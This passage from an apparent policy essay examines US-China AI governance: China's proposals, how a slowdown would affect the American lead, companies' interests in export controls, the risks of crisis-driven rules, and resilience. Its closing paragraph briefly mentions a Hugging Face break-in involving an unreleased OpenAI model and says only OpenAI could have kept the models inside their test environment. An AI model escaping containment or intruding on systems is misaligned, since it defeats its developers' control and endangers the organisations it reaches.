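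Xi's position follows China's earlier policy documents. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, the Chinese government called for AI to remain under human control and supported an international governance body within the UN framework. It also opposed exclusive blocs and technological barriers that prevent other countries from developing AI, an obvious reference to American controls on chip exports. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, probably to be based in Shanghai.

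Neither proposal commits China to slow down or to admit foreign inspectors. A country that is behind would benefit if the leader slowed, so China's support for common rules is weak evidence of what it would give up. Washington would learn much more from pre-release tests that experts from both countries could check.

### Whether slowing down would give China the lead

Sedensky reports that Trump's main argument against a slowdown is that it would help China catch up. The argument is strongest against a long slowdown by the United States alone. Suppose American and Chinese labs advance at the same speed and the Americans are six months ahead. If the Americans slow to two-thirds of that speed and the Chinese do not, the lead shrinks by a third of a month each month and disappears after 18 months. A four-month lead would last a year. Recent estimates of the American lead range from about four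 to seven months, so the extra year or two that Amodei wants for safety work could erase most or all of that lead.

The calculation changes if Chinese progress depends partly on distilling American models, as Meserole testified. If Chinese labs had less to copy and slowed to five-sixths of their former speed, they would need 36 months to close a six-month gap. A shortage of computing power could also hold them back, since Chinese companies own just over 5% of the world's total. The argument doesn't apply to a slowdown that both countries keep, or to audits and incident reports that take little time.

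AI companies have a commercial interest in the argument. In March 2025 OpenAI cited competition with China when it asked the White House to override state AI laws and protect its use of copyrighted material for training. The experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed had described warnings of an arms race as one way companies influence officials.

Companies disagree about export controls, generally in line with their commercial interests. Nvidia, which sells AI chips, has argued that the controls cost American companies sales and encourage China to make its own chips. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25% of the revenue. Anthropic, which buys computing power and competes with Chinese models, wants stricter controls.

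A company can have an interest in an argument and still be right, but consistency is some evidence of sincerity. Chip controls can lengthen the American lead, which would make it safer to give up some of that lead by slowing AI development. Someone who supports both chip controls and a slowdown is at least consistent. A company is harder to believe if it opposes safety rules because China might catch up, but also wants to sell China the chips it needs to do so.

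*The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States kept chip controls out of its pre-summit proposal on AI incidents. This made the proposal easier to agree on. But relaxing the controls is one of the few things Washington could offer in return for inspections, so a more ambitious agreement would probably have to cover the controls.

### Why a crisis might not help

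A frightened legislature can pass bad laws. The United States enacted the Patriot Act less than seven weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and Americans spent years arguing over the surveillance powers it gave the government. Emergency AI rules could similarly give officials broad powers over models without much thought about how a later administration might use those powers.

Companies could also shape the rules. After a disaster, the developer would hold most of the records of what its model had done, and officials would need its engineers to explain them. A lab could also bring its own draft law, as Anthropic did in Congress in October. Wilkinson and colleagues expect an emergency to break the deadlock. If they are right that private firms have most of the relevant information, regulatory capture would be more likely in that emergency. Their proposal to draft agreements in advance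 would reduce this risk only if public bodies wrote the drafts.

An AI disaster might also divide the public. Republicans and Democrats do not yet differ strongly on AI regulation, but they soon did on COVID-19. From January 2027 a Democratic Congress will face a Republican president. Democrats could blame a disaster on his light regulation, while he could blame the company or China. Voters who now agree that AI needs more rules might then disagree about what went wrong. This is a reason to pass laws before a crisis, while both parties' voters still want them.

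The United States and China could quarrel over blame for an AI crisis, as they did over the origin of COVID-19. They would be more likely to agree on the facts if they had already chosen investigators they both trusted.

States have also sometimes acted before a disaster. In 1995 they agreed to ban laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them in battle. China and the United States both later joined the ban. In November 2024 Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The EU passed its AI Act without waiting for a catastrophe.

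These precedents refute the claim that states never act in time. But blinding lasers had limited military value, the nuclear statement was not a treaty, and the EU already had a shared court and executive. None required two rivals to give up something that each thought might decide the contest between them. The precedents therefore do not refute the narrower claim that binding limits on frontier AI may require a crisis.

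### Reform without waiting for a crisis

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue for institutional reform and for resilience, which means making society better able to withstand harm from AI. They consider resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change.

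Resilience has a great advantage over a slowdown because nobody has to trust a rival. A hospital that repairs its software is safer whatever China or OpenAI does. WannaCry exploited a flaw that Microsoft had fixed two months earlier, so hospitals could have avoided much of the damage without any treaty. Money and staff for such work are also easier to defend in a divided Congress than a limit on American AI, because they don't slow anyone down.

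The case for relying mainly on resilience is weaker if a model can do great harm before organisations adopt it. Kapoor and colleagues take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume this will lead to superintelligence. The Hugging Face break-in involved a model that OpenAI had not released, so slow adoption by customers would not have prevented it. Better security at Hugging Face might have stopped the intrusion, but only OpenAI could have kept the models inside their test environment.
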